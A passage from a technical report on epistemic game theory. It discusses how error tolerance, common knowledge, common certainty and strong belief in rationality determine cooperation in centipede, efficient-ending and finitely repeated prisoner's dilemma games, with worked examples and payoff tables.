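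Each player's plan is nevertheless rational at every vertex:

- **Ann at v5.** She gets 5 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so she plans to continue.
- **Bob at v4.** Ann has made two errors, one more than he tolerates. He may now consider it possible that she will stop at v5, and continuing would then give him 0 instead of 1. He does not know that continuing would be better, so he can rationally stop.
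- **Ann at v3.** Bob has made one error, which she tolerates. She still expects him to stop at v4, so she stops and takes 2 instead of 1.
- **Bob at v2.** He tolerates Ann's one error and still expects her to stop at v3. He stops and takes 3 instead of 2.
- **Ann at v1.** She knows that Bob would stop at v2, so she stops and takes 4 instead of 3.

Taşdemir represents this with seven states. Ann can tell them all apart, and Bob confuses only two. In both, play reaches v4 and Bob stops there, but Ann would continue at v5 in one and stop in the other. Bob's confusion is enough to end the game at v1, because each earlier mover foresees that the next mover will stop, and so stops first.

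The same plan cannot work in the three-move game if players tolerate one error. Ann would plan to stop at v1 and continue at v3, and Bob would plan to stop at v2. Play could reach v2 only through an error by Ann. That error would be her first, so Bob has to keep believing that she would continue at v3. He knows that continuing would give him 3 and stopping only 1, so his plan is irrational, and the players cannot have common knowledge of rationality while he holds it. In Halpern's model, F4n for n = 1 removes the state that made Bob's stop reasonable, where Ann errs again at v3.

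For larger n, Taşdemir extends the five-move game to 2n+3 moves. Stopping at v1 gives both players 2n+2, and the payoff from stopping falls by 1 at each later vertex until it reaches 0 at the last. If nobody stops, both get 2n+3. By the time Bob chooses at the second-to-last vertex, Ann has made n+1 errors, one more than he tolerates.

The counterexamples show only that cooperation can fail in these longer games. The seven-state model also has a state where both players continue throughout, know that they will, and get 5 each. Their rationality is common knowledge in that state too.

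Once the tolerance level allows Bob to doubt Ann, the payoffs determine how much doubt it takes to change his move. Suppose he weighs probabilities at v4. Stopping gives him 1, while continuing gives him 5, or 0 if Ann stops at v5, so he should stop only if he thinks the chance that she will stop is above 4/5. In the 13-move game for n = 5, the corresponding figure is 12/13, or about 92%. But if both players lost 100 when Ann stopped at v5, instead of getting nothing, Bob should stop at v4 even if he thought the chance of that was only 4%.

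### How tolerance protects cooperation

Every error in the five-move game is a move that backward induction recommends, so an observer who compared the moves with the backward induction solution would find no errors on the way to v5. Continuing at v1 is an error for Ann only because she knows that Bob would stop at v2. If Bob were going to continue, the same move would be correct. The players count these moves as errors because they started out expecting each other to stop.

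Tolerance protects cooperation in the efficient-ending game by ruling out that pessimistic starting point. If Bob would overlook one error, he cannot rationally plan to stop at v2. Ann knows this, so she has no reason to stop at v1, and both players get 3. Bob never has to overlook an error, because he now expects Ann's first move. In the centipede game, where Ann stops immediately under backward induction, the same condition works against cooperation.

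This protection depends on what Ann knows about Bob's tolerance. If he would overlook an error but she believes he would not, she still stops at v1, and both get 2. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all players have the same tolerance level and that this level is common knowledge.

The counting argument also covers agents with different tolerances, a case Taşdemir does not discuss. In the three-move game only Bob's tolerance matters, because Ann moves at v1, before anyone has made an error, and at v3, where she has no one left to predict. More generally, if the players strictly alternate, with Ann moving first and tolerating a errors while Bob tolerates b, backward induction is the only solution as long as the number of moves does not exceed the smaller of 2a+3 and 2b+2. With a = 0 and b = 1, for example, this holds for games of up to three moves. The second mover's tolerance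 matters slightly more, because by the time he has to judge the first mover, she has already moved once more than he has.

### Imagined errors and real ones

The errors counted in the theorem are hypothetical. In the five-move game, Ann stops at v1, as everyone knew she would, so none of the three errors happens. The model cannot represent an error that Bob actually sees, because the players know each other's plans, and what a player knows is true.

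Applying the result to observed deviations requires replacing knowledge with belief and assuming that players would respond to a real surprise exactly as they respond to an imagined one. Nothing in the proof supports the second assumption. A player who plans to overlook one error may find that harder once the error has harmed her, or easier if she can see that it was an accident.

The definitions explain why Taşdemir sees no way to treat an error as a signal of a cooperative aim. The test for an error changes one move and holds everyone else's plans fixed, including Bob's plan to stop at v2, so Ann's attempt to reach (5,5) always looks like a way of getting 3 instead of 4. F3 then preserves her own plan to stop at v3, and F4n makes Bob continue to expect it. A tolerant Bob therefore keeps both his belief that Ann is rational and his original prediction of what she will do next, although her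 first move gives him good reason to revise that prediction.

As a result, a player's cooperation counts as evidence against her rationality. By the time play reaches v4, Ann has twice passed up a sure payoff to keep the game going. In the model, those two moves allow Bob to suspect that she will play irrationally at v5. Bob would interpret her moves quite differently under a rule that let him keep believing she is rational but revise his prediction of her plans. Taşdemir suggests such a rule as a next step.

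Counting errors also leaves out how serious each one is and what caused it. An error that lowers a payoff by 1 uses up as much tolerance as one that lowers it by 100, and a garbled message uses up as much as a bad decision. Artemov's list of excusable mistakes suggests that the cause should matter most. If Oxford's men had known that the fog was to blame, they would have learned little about Montagu's loyalty even from several volleys. The cutoff at n also prevents Bob's confidence in Ann from declining gradually. He must keep his expectations unchanged through her first n errors, but may consider almost anything possible after the next one.

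Taşdemir considers tolerance of one error a meaningful assumption for people and argues that backward induction is then the only solution in any game they could realistically analyse. People can manage only one or two levels of reasoning about what others think, and solving a game from the end takes roughly as many levels as the game has moves. The analysis therefore applies to people only in games of about three or four moves, where tolerating one error is enough. For the theorem to apply to players who can analyse longer games, they must tolerate one more error for every two additional moves.

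### Consecutive moves and larger groups

The proof also relies on the players taking turns. If one player can move several times in a row, she can exceed the number of errors the others tolerate much sooner. Suppose Ann moves at v1 and v2, Bob at v3, and Ann again at v4. Stopping at these vertices gives each player 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and each gets 4 if nobody stops. If they expect each other to stop at the first three vertices, Ann has to make two errors before Bob moves. With n = 1 he may then doubt that she will continue at v4, so stopping at v3 is rational for him, and Ann stops at v1. This game has only four moves, and the prediction would hold at that length if the players alternated.

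The same counting argument allows longer games when there are more players. Taşdemir works only with two-player examples and gives no bound for larger groups, but one follows from steps 2 to 4 of the proof. Suppose N agents move in strict rotation. After Nn moves, each agent has moved exactly n times, so none can have made more than n errors. If the game has at most Nn+2 moves, every agent who still has to predict a later choice has at most Nn moves before her. F4n therefore applies wherever the proof needs it, and backward induction is the only solution. For two agents, this gives Taşdemir's limit of 2n+2. With a tolerance of one error, the result holds for games of up to five moves with three agents and up to seven moves with five agents.

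The limit rises slowly because F4n depends on whichever player has made the most errors. Once one agent makes more than n errors, the condition no longer preserves beliefs about any agent's rationality. In a six-move version of the game with n = 1, where Ann, Bob and Carol move in rotation, Ann has made two errors and Carol one by the time Bob moves at v5. Bob may then doubt that Carol will move rationally at the last node because of Ann's errors.

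A condition that counted each player's errors separately would avoid this. Bob could then doubt only a player who had personally made more than n errors, and the doubt would matter only if she still had a move to make, so she would need at least n+2 moves in total. When N players move in rotation, nobody has more than n+1 moves in a game of up to N(n+1) moves, so all such games would be safe. For n = 1, the limit would be six moves with three agents and ten with five. With two players, both versions of the condition give the same limit, which may be why the difference does not come up in Taşdemir's paper.

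### Later work

The tolerance model seems to have had little follow-up. Taşdemir's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Considerations on Extensive-Form Games* (2016), which Artemov advised, starts with tolerance and covers several other topics, including players who cannot assign probabilities to outcomes and a truthful outsider who influences a game by controlling what the players know. *Games With Tolerant Players* (2017) uses "tolerance" differently, to mean a player's willingness to accept somewhat less than the best available payoff.

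Artemov has since worked with Prud'homme on players who lack reliable knowledge of each other's rationality from the start. Their paper, *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), cites Taşdemir's joint work on manipulating what players know but doesn't cite the tolerance model. In their game, a cautious player judges each move by the worst payoff that could follow it. The other player can influence her by truthfully committing to some of his later moves, which rules out outcomes she would otherwise worry about. They prove that he can bring about any outcome achievable this way with no more commitments than he has moves in the game.

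Such a commitment could replace tolerance in the efficient-ending game. At v2, a cautious Bob is sure of 1 if he stops but could get 0 if he continues. If Ann has credibly committed to continuing at v3, continuing guarantees him 3, so he continues however many errors he thinks she has made. Both players gain because they want the same outcome. In one of Artemov and Prud'homme's examples, where the players' interests conflict, the commitment lowers the cautious player's payoff from 3 to 2 and raises the other player's from 2 to 3.

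## Can agents known to be rational keep going in the centipede game?

Ann and Bob can be rational and still keep the centipede game going if, at the start of play, each is only certain that the other is rational. Unlike knowledge, certainty can be mistaken. If their rationality is common knowledge and they take account of what they see during play, Ann has to stop at her first move. In one model, play gets as far as v3 even though rationality is common knowledge, but only because the model's definition of rationality lets Bob ignore something he has just learned.

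### Knowledge held before play starts

Aumann's 1998 note on the centipede game includes an example with three states and three moves. The table extends it to four moves by adding Bob's choice at v4. The extension, and the check below that it meets Stalnaker's definition of rationality, are this report's work, not Aumann's.

| State | Ann at v1 | Bob at v2 | Ann at v3 | Bob at v4 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
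| 1 | continue | continue | stop | stop | (2,2) |
| 2 | stop | continue | continue | stop | (1,1) |
| 3 | stop | stop | continue | stop | (1,1) |

The actual state is 1. Ann cannot tell state 2 from state 3, and Bob cannot tell state 1 from state 2. This connects all three states, so something is common knowledge in state 1 only if it is true in all of them.

At the vertices that play reaches, the choices pass the test as follows:

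- **Ann at v1 in state 1.** She knows that Bob will continue, so she gets 2 by continuing and then stopping at v3. Stopping at once would give her 1.
- **Bob at v2 in state 1.** He considers states 1 and 2 possible. In state 1 Ann would stop at v3, so he would get 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping. In state 2 she would continue at v3, and he would get 4. He does not know that stopping is better, so continuing counts as rational.
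- **Ann at v3 in state 1.** She gets 2 by stopping and would get 1 by continuing.
- **Ann at v1 in states 2 and 3.** If she continued, Bob might continue too, which would let her take 2 at v3, or he might stop and leave her with 0. She does not know that continuing is better, so she can rationally take the certain 1.

Stalnaker's definition also covers choices at vertices that play does not reach. Each of these choices is evaluated in the nearest state where play reaches that vertex, which requires adding four states to the model. In state 4 both players continue until Bob stops at v4, and in state 5 nobody stops. Ann cannot tell these two states apart. In states 6 and 7 Ann continues at v1 and Bob stops at v2 (and would stop at v4). Ann would continue at v3 in state 6 but stop there in state 7, and Bob cannot tell these two states apart.

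The nearest state to 2 in which play reaches v2 is state 4. There, Bob knows that Ann would continue at v3, so he is right to continue. The nearest such state to 3 is state 6, where Bob thinks Ann may stop at v3, so he can rationally stop at v2. The nearest state to both 2 and 3 in which play reaches v3 is state 4. There, Ann thinks Bob may continue at v4, which would give her 3, so she can rationally continue. Bob always plans to stop at v4, which gives him 4 instead of 3.

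Both players are therefore rational at every vertex in states 1, 2 and 3. Bob blunders at v4 in state 5, but that state is not connected to the first three. Rationality in Stalnaker's sense is common knowledge in state 1, and both players get 2 instead of the 1 that backward induction gives them.

Tolerance for one error removes this cooperation. The game has four moves, which is within Taşdemir's limit, so Ann must stop at once. Tolerance rules out her doubt about Bob at v3. In states 2 and 3 she knows that he would stop at v4, and because each player has moved only once before v3, a tolerant Ann must keep that prediction. She would then plan to stop at v3, and Bob, knowing this, would stop at v2. Unlike in the efficient-ending game, cooperation here depends on the doubt that tolerance rules out.

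Ann has little reason for the doubt in any case. In state 2 she already thought Bob might continue at v2, and he could do so rationally, so seeing him do it should not make her expect a blunder at v4. Taşdemir's condition excludes this model even when n = 0, because play could reach v3 without anyone making an error. The model is allowed only under Halpern's first three conditions.

### What Bob learns when he has to move

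Bob's choice in state 1 faces a simpler objection. He continues because the state might be 2, but in state 2 Ann stops at v1 and he never gets a turn. Once he reaches v2, he can rule that state out. He then knows that Ann will stop at v3, so he should take 3 now instead of 2 later.

Aumann distinguishes two tests of rationality. The *ex ante* test uses what a player knows at the start of play. The *ex post* test adds the fact that play has reached the vertex where she must choose. She is ex post rational there if, with this added information, she knows of no other strategy that would give her a higher conditional payoff. Bob passes the ex ante test at v2 in state 1 but fails the ex post test.

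Aumann's 1995 theorem uses the ex ante test because it is simpler. The theorem also holds for the ex post test, since every player who is ex post rational is also ex ante rational. The choice of test does matter for material rationality, which ignores the vertices that play does not reach. In Aumann's three-state example, Ann and Bob have common knowledge of ex ante material rationality, yet both continue at their first moves. He calls this a "quirk" of the definition. Halpern's version of Stalnaker's definition has the same quirk because it applies the ex ante test in the nearest state.

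The quirk disappears under the ex post test. Aumann proves that if the players' ex post material rationality is common knowledge at the start of a centipede game of any length, the first player stops immediately. For the four-move game, he considers all the states in which this is common knowledge and works out the furthest that play gets in any of them.

1. Suppose that play gets to v4 in one of these states. Bob stops there, because 4 is more than 3. Ann knew at v3 that he would, so she gave up 2 for 1, which is irrational.
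2. Suppose that v3 is the furthest that play ever gets. Ann then stops whenever play reaches v3. Bob knew this at v2, so he gave up 3 for 2.
3. Suppose that v2 is the furthest. Bob then stops whenever play reaches v2. Ann knew this at v1, so she gave up 1 for 0.

That leaves only v1. No step of the proof depends on what a player would do at a vertex that play does not reach, so selection functions and revised beliefs are irrelevant to it. Aumann remarks that the whole dispute about such "if" sentences can be avoided in this game.

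In Halpern's five-state model of the efficient-ending game, play reaches v2 in both of the states that Bob considers possible there, so he cannot learn which state he is in from having to move. He can still rationally plan to stop, and Ann still stops at v1. Common knowledge of rationality with updating therefore allows the belief revision that prevents cooperation in the efficient-ending game, but rules out cooperation in the centipede game.

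That knowledge survives a move can be treated as a separate assumption. Fitting's *Reasoning About Games* formalises a five-move centipede in a logic with separate operators for players' knowledge and for moves. Under a condition called Perfect Recall, a player who knows before a move that something will be true after it still knows it afterwards. Anything she considers possible after the move must then have developed from something she considered possible before it, which is close to Halpern's F4. Perfect Recall preserves any fixed number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" through a move. Fitting suspects that it does not preserve common knowledge, and so adds a further condition for results about centipedes of every length.

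### Certainty that can turn out to be wrong

Aumann warns that even if rationality in his theorem is defined as maximising expected payoffs, "knowledge" must still mean absolute certainty. Believing something with probability 1 is not enough.

Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, set out a standard principle for revising beliefs. Someone who receives new information should continue to exclude every state she excluded before, unless the information rules out all the states she considered possible. In that case she must form new beliefs without guidance from the principle. They also prove that a person who follows the principle and believes something must believe that she will go on believing it. Bob can therefore begin the game certain that Ann is rational and certain that he will never doubt it, and then doubt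 it after her first move.

*Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (Ben-Porath, 1992) works out what this allows. Players in its model have beliefs about each other at every vertex. They update by Bayes' rule after a move to which they gave positive probability. After a move to which they gave probability zero, they may adopt any belief consistent with the moves so far. A player is rational if her strategy is best at every vertex given her beliefs there. Common certainty has the same infinite series of levels as common knowledge, but with probability-1 belief in place of knowledge.

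Ben-Porath proves that common certainty of rationality at the start allows exactly the outcomes that survive the deletion procedure which Dekel and Gul also recommend. In the four-move centipede each player has three strategies that differ in their effects:

| | Bob stops at v2 | Bob continues at v2, stops at v4 | Bob never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at v1** | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,1) |
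| **Ann continues at v1, stops at v3** | (0,3) | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| **Ann never stops** | (0,3) | (1,4) | (3,3) |

The first round removes Bob's plan never to stop, which is weakly dominated because stopping at v4 is never worse for him and is better if Ann never stops. Every other strategy is the best reply to some strategy of the other player, so this round removes nothing else.

After that, the procedure removes only strongly dominated strategies. Ann's plan never to stop now gives her 0 if Bob stops at v2 and 1 if he continues. Tossing a coin between her other two strategies would give her 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the procedure also removes her plan never to stop.

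The procedure ends there. Bob's plan to continue at v2 survives because it is now only weakly dominated. Stopping at v2 is better for him if Ann continues at v1, but the two plans are equally good if she stops at v1. Play can therefore end at v1, v2 or v3, with payoffs of (1,1), (0,3) or (2,2), but it cannot reach v4. Ben-Porath finds the same for a four-move centipede with different payoffs. His theorem assumes that no player gets the same payoff at two end points. This game has such ties, but small payoff changes that break them don't affect any step of the procedure.

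The outcome (2,2) arises from beliefs like these. Bob begins certain that Ann is rational and that she will stop at v1, as she would if she expected him to stop at v2. When she continues, he decides that she is irrational and will probably continue at v3 too, so he continues, hoping to get 4. Ann thinks it more likely than not that Bob will react this way, so her expected payoff from continuing at v1 is more than 1. At v3 she has no reason to doubt that he is rational, so she expects him to stop at v4 and stops first. If she is wrong about his reaction and he stops at v2, the outcome is (0,3).

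Bob correctly believes at first that Ann is rational, but he abandons that belief because he was wrong about what she would do at v1. He could not have made that mistake under common knowledge of rationality, which is why Aumann's theorem and Ben-Porath's do not conflict.

Bob can interpret Ann's move in other ways, and Ben-Porath discusses three. She may be irrational, and equally likely to stop or continue at v3. She may be rational but believe that Bob is irrational. Or she may be rational, believe that he is rational too, and expect him to conclude that she is not. In Ben-Porath's version of the game, Bob should continue if he accepts either of the first two interpretations and stop if he accepts the third. All three involve doubt about a player's rationality at some level of belief. Ben-Porath cites Reny's proof that such doubt is unavoidable because common certainty of rationality is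 impossible at v2. He thinks it is hard to argue that, without that certainty, any one of these interpretations is clearly more plausible than the others.

### Conditions that make Ann stop again

Cooperation occurs in this example only if Bob is taken completely by surprise. Ben-Porath's second theorem adds conditions that prevent such surprise. At the start of play, it must be commonly certain that each player gives some positive probability to the other's actual strategy and beliefs. It must also be commonly certain which strategies and beliefs each player considers possible. The result is then always a Nash equilibrium outcome, meaning one produced by strategies where neither player could do better by changing only her own. In every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, the first player stops at once, as Rosenthal observed of his original example.

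The first of these conditions is enough for a centipede of any length, and the four-move game needs even less. Suppose there is common certainty of rationality at the start, Ann continues at v1, and she is certain that Bob gave this move some probability. Her move then does not make him doubt her rationality. He can also infer that she gave some probability to his continuing, since otherwise she would have stopped. So if he continues, she will not be surprised, and she will still expect him to stop at v4. He concludes that she will stop at v3, so he stops at v2. Ann can foresee all this, and continuing would give her 0, so she stops at v1 after all.

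Ben-Porath motivates the conditions by supposing that people give an event probability zero only if they have compelling evidence against it. The first condition then assumes that compelling evidence never misleads anyone, and the second that each player sees whatever compelling evidence the other has. These assumptions require less than knowing the other's strategy, but they still demand a lot of two players who meet for the first time, because they must be commonly certain as well as true.

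These conditions do not guarantee cooperation in the efficient-ending game. Ann can stop at v1 because she is sure that Bob would stop at v2, and Bob can be sure that she will stop at v1. Both beliefs are correct, and neither player could gain by changing plans alone, so (2,2) is also a Nash equilibrium outcome. Bob gives zero probability only to Ann continuing at v1, which she does not do, so he may still think the worst of her when he imagines her continuing.

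To get backward induction in every game of perfect information, Ben-Porath had to introduce slips, which are mistakes in carrying out a strategy rather than in reasoning. His third theorem assumes that at the start it is commonly certain that the players are rational, that any slip could happen, and that each slip is unlikely. Bob can then explain an unexpected move by Ann as a slip and still believe that she is rational, so the argument that starts from the last vertex works throughout the game. Ben-Porath reported finding no interesting set of assumptions that gives this result without slips.

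How unlikely the slips must be depends on the game. Suppose that every intended move goes wrong independently with the same probability e, and that both players know this. In the four-move centipede, stopping is the best plan at every vertex for any e below one half. In the efficient-ending game, stopping at v1 gives Ann 2 and continuing gives her 3(1 − e)² + e on average, so continuing is better only if e is below about 23%. Attributing surprises to slips therefore supports cooperation in the efficient-ending game only if slips are rare enough.

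### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Stuart (1997), in *Common belief of rationality in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, examined the same question for a game where the players choose simultaneously. Ben-Porath's theorems do not cover such games, but we can work through the four-round version directly. The answer again depends on whether a player can be taken completely by surprise.

Suppose that Bob begins certain that Ann will defect in every round, so he plans to defect too. If she cooperates in round 1, he will decide that she is an irrational player who will cooperate in round 2 and then copy his previous move until the end. Against such a player he does best by cooperating in rounds 2 and 3 and defecting in round 4. If she defects in round 2, he will give up on her and defect from then on. Ann knows all this about him, and her best reply produces the following play:

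| Round | Ann | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | defect | (0,5) |
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate | (3,3) |
| 3 | defect | cooperate | (5,0) |
| 4 | defect | defect | (1,1) |

Both finish with 9, whereas each would have received 4 if both had always defected. Both are rational, and they can have common certainty of this at the start. Ann is certain of Bob's actual plan. Bob expects Ann to defect throughout because he thinks she expects him to do the same, and defecting is rational for a player with that expectation. Only his expectation about her first move is wrong.

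Now suppose that each player gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy and beliefs, and that this too is commonly certain at the start. Then both players always defect, by an argument much like Aumann's for the centipede. Take the latest round in which anyone cooperates in any situation the players' common certainty allows, and suppose Ann cooperates in it. Nothing has surprised her up to that point, so she still expects both of them to defect in every later round, which gives her 1 in each. If she defected now, she would gain in this round, and by defecting afterwards she could still get at least 1 in each later round, so her cooperation is irrational. The same holds for Bob, so there can be no such round.

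*An epistemic approach to explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cao, 2021) shows that, without any assumption about what the players believe about each other's rationality, rational players can produce any sequence of moves that ends with both defecting in the last round, if the range of possible beliefs is rich enough. They can even rationally forgive a defection, if they believe that forgiving will start a run of cooperation and retaliating will lead to defection for the rest of the game.

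In the four-round example, Bob fails to see that Ann is rational and made her first move because she expects to profit from his surprise. Common certainty of rationality at the start allows this mistake, but strong belief in rationality would require him to keep believing she is rational for as long as her moves were consistent with it.

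## What may an agent infer from a deviation, and how much cooperation does that allow?

When Ann makes a move that Bob had ruled out, he has to give up something he believed about her. He may decide that she meant to make the move he expected and slipped, in which case he can infer little from the move about what she will do next. Or he may decide that she made the move on purpose and that he was wrong about her plan, in which case he needs to work out which plan would explain it.

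Most formal models of games cannot distinguish what a player intends from what she does, because her strategy stands for both. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) separates the two by defining a player's plan as her beliefs about her own moves, from which her actual moves may depart. Whether Bob reasons by backward or forward induction, he starts out expecting Ann to follow her plan. If her move surprises him, he explains it under backward induction as a one-off departure from her plan, and under forward induction as part of a plan he had not expected.

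### Treating the move as a mistake

Bob believes in Ann's future rationality if, at every vertex, he is certain that she will choose rationally from then on, whatever she has done so far. Andrés Perea studied this condition in 2014. According to Battigalli and De Vito, his main result for games like these, which requires perfect information and no relevant ties, is that players use only their backward induction strategies if, at every vertex, they would commonly believe in each other's rationality in the rest of the game. Perea's condition amounts to an unlimited tolerance of errors, applied to beliefs instead of knowledge.

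With this rule, the players get (3,3) in the efficient-ending game and (1,1) in the four-move centipede, as in Aumann's theorem. Unlike the theorem, the rule specifies what Bob should expect if Ann makes an unexpected move.

*Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure that also works when players choose simultaneously or do not know each other's payoffs. The procedure starts with all strategies and deletes some in each round. A strategy survives if, at every point in the game, it is a best response to some belief about how the others will continue. That belief may include only continuations of strategies that survived the previous round, but those strategies need not lead to that point. At v2 in the centipede game, after seeing Ann continue at v1, Bob can therefore expect her to play the later part of a strategy that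 would have stopped at v1. He thereby allows that her first move may have been a mistake.

Catonini and Penta prove that, from any vertex onwards, the procedure gives the same predictions as it would for a new game starting there. An agent that follows the procedure can therefore ignore how play reached the current vertex when it predicts what the others will do.

The word "mistake" is slightly misleading, however. The procedure requires Bob to expect rational choices from now on, but he may still think Ann made her first move on purpose. Catonini and Penta call backward-induction reasoning "agnostic" on this point. If Bob is unsure of Ann's payoffs, he may also draw any conclusion about them from an unexpected move.

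### Why only later rationality matters

Backward induction does not require any belief about whether earlier moves were rational. Balkenborg and Winter (1997) proved this within Aumann's model in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*. They define "forward knowledge of rationality" starting from the end of the game. The last mover is rational, the mover before her is rational and knows that the last mover is, and each earlier mover is rational and knows that everyone who moves later meets the condition.

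A small adaptation of Aumann's proof shows that forward knowledge is enough for backward induction. It is also the weakest sufficient condition stated using only the players' rationality and their knowledge of it, if the condition has to work for every game with the same order of moves. Balkenborg and Winter illustrate why it is the weakest with two players who move once each. They take any model and build a second one in which the players know the same things and are rational in the same states. There, the players make their backward induction moves only in states where the first mover is rational and knows that the second is. A condition of this kind that guarantees backward induction in every model can therefore hold only in those states.

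This result explains why a surprising move need not undermine the argument. When Ann continues at v1 in the centipede, Bob learns about her choice at v1, but his own decision depends on what she will do at v3. Balkenborg and Winter suggest that the contradictions critics found in common knowledge of rationality come from what players know about choices at past vertices, and might not arise with forward knowledge.

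Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper reached a similar position in 2009. They derive backward induction from rationality and common knowledge of stable belief in rationality, where a belief is stable if it survives everything the players can learn during the game. At each point, they judge a player's rationality only by the choices still open to her. Bob can therefore learn that Ann chose badly at v1 and still consistently believe that she is rational.

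Battigalli and De Vito avoid contradiction in a different way. Their players are certain throughout the game that everyone plans optimally and expects the others to follow their plans from now on. No move can refute this belief, because it concerns only what players think. If Ann continues at v1, Bob still believes that her plan was optimal and concludes that she departed from it.

These results show that Bob can keep expecting rational choices without contradiction, but not that he would be right to. Binmore argues that past moves are evidence about future ones, and the rule assumes without argument that they are not.

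### Looking for the plan behind the move

Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he starts out certain of it and stays certain for as long as her moves are consistent with rationality. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, describe this as a "working hypothesis". Unlike Taşdemir's tolerance model, strong belief lets Bob change his prediction of what Ann will do.

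Bob has first-order strong belief in rationality if he strongly believes that Ann is rational. He has second-order strong belief if he also strongly believes that she is rational and has first-order strong belief herself. Higher orders are defined in the same way, and players who satisfy all of them have common strong belief in rationality. If Ann's moves rule out the most sophisticated reasoning that Bob attributed to her, he attributes to her the most sophisticated reasoning that still fits what she did. He stops believing that she is rational only when no rational plan fits her moves.

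In the efficient-ending game, if Bob has first-order strong belief, he takes Ann's first move as a sign that she is aiming for (3,3), and he continues. If Ann has second-order strong belief, she foresees this and continues at v1.

What Bob may infer when Ann continues at v1 depends on his working hypothesis. Suppose it is that Ann is rational and expects him to stop at v2. This implies that she will stop at v1, so when she continues she refutes the combined hypothesis, and Bob may then think anything about her. If his hypothesis were only that she is rational, her move would not refute it. As Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out, strong belief has the unusual feature that a player can strongly believe a claim without strongly believing a weaker claim that follows from it.

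In the four-move centipede, each additional order of strong belief ends the game one vertex earlier, provided that the model includes every belief the players could have:

| Order of strong belief that both players satisfy | What it adds | Latest point at which play can end |
|---|---|---|
| none, only rationality | Bob stops at v4 | v4, with (1,4) |
| first | Ann foresees this and stops at v3 | v3, with (2,2) |
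| second | Bob foresees this and stops at v2 | v2, with (0,3) |
| third | Ann foresees this and stops at v1 | v1, with (1,1) |

The outcome (2,2) is possible with first-order strong belief because Bob thinks that Ann is rational but doubts his rationality, and so hopes he will not stop at v4. In Ben-Porath's model, he instead decided that she was irrational. Second-order strong belief also rules out explaining her moves by her doubt about him. Bob must then assume that Ann expects him to stop at v4, if her moves are consistent with that. They are, because she may have expected him to continue at v2, which would let her take 2 at v3.

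### A game in which the rules disagree

Both rules tell Bob to continue at v2 in the efficient-ending game and, with enough orders of belief, to stop there in the centipede. They give him different advice in a game that Battigalli and Siniscalchi take from Reny. The order of moves is the same as in the centipede, but the payoffs are different:

| How play ends | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at v1 | (3,0) |
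| Bob stops at v2 | (1,2) |
| Ann stops at v3 | (2,1) |
| Bob stops at v4 | (0,3) |
| Nobody stops | (4,0) |

By backward induction, everyone stops. Bob prefers 3 to 0 at v4, Ann prefers 2 to 0 at v3, Bob prefers 2 to 1 at v2, and Ann prefers 3 to 1 at v1.

Now suppose Ann continues at v1. If Bob believes in her future rationality, he expects her to stop at v3, so he stops and takes 2. If he instead strongly believes that she is rational, he concludes that she isn't planning to stop at v3, because that plan would give her at most 2 when she could have had 3. She must be hoping for 4, which is worth the risk only if she thinks it at least two thirds likely that he will continue at both of his vertices. Bob therefore expects her to continue at v3, so he continues too, planning to stop at v4 and take 3.

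In this game, Bob cannot believe both that Ann's first move was rational and that she expects him to be rational at v4. Under strong belief, he keeps the first belief and drops the second, while under belief in future rationality he does the opposite.

Ann nevertheless stops at v1 under either rule, because continuing gives her 1 if Bob would stop at v2, and at most 2 if he would continue there and stop at v4. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that this agreement holds in every game of perfect information in which no player gets the same payoff at two end points, if the model contains every possible system of beliefs. Rational players with strong belief of a high enough order then reach the backward induction outcome, although their plans at unreached vertices may differ from backward induction.

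The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Battigalli, but Reny's game shows roughly why the outcome stays the same. Suppose that both players satisfied every order of strong belief and Ann still continued at v1. Bob would then have no reason to lower his opinion of her reasoning. He would assume that she expected him to stop at v4 and therefore planned to stop at v3, so he would stop at v2 and leave her with 1. Ann can foresee this, so she stops at v1. Bob reasons differently only if she continues anyway, which shows that she does not satisfy every order.

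### How much cooperation each order allows

The centipede table shows cooperation shrinking as the order of strong belief rises. Cao proves a precise version of this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a sufficiently rich model, rational players with strong belief of order m − 1 can produce any sequence of moves in which both defect in the last m rounds, and no other sequence. For m = 1, this requires only rationality. For the four-round game, the theorem gives these limits:

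| m | Strong belief required | Rounds in which players can cooperate | Possible sequences | Highest payoff that both can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 to 3 | 64 | 10 |
| 2 | first order | 1 and 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | second order | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | third order | none | 1 | 4 |

Each additional order lowers both players' payoffs by 2, because it replaces one more round of mutual cooperation, worth 3 each, with mutual defection, worth 1 each.

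Defection spreads backwards from the last round, where every rational player defects whatever has happened before. Suppose Ann is in round 3 and has first-order strong belief. A rational Bob could have made any of the moves she has seen, so she must still think that he is rational and will defect in round 4 whatever she does now. Cooperating in round 3 cannot earn her anything later, so she defects. If she has second-order strong belief, she expects Bob to reason this way in round 3, so she defects in round 2. If she has third-order strong belief, she defects in round 1.

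The harder half of the theorem shows that play in the earlier rounds is unrestricted. Cao constructs beliefs under which each player expects the other to cooperate for one round longer than she will. With m = 1, Ann can expect Bob to cooperate in all four rounds unless someone defects, after which he would always defect. Her best plan is to cooperate three times and defect in round 4, for an expected total of 14. Defecting from round 3 would give her 12, and defecting from the start only 8. If Bob has the same expectations about her, both cooperate for three rounds and defect in the fourth, and each gets 10.

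With m = 2, Ann expects Bob to defect in round 4 but to cooperate until then if nobody has defected. She plans to defect in round 3, which she expects to bring her total to 12. Bob plans the same, so both finish with 8. They cooperate in the first two rounds because each wrongly expects to defect before the other.

### Why a player might forgive a defection

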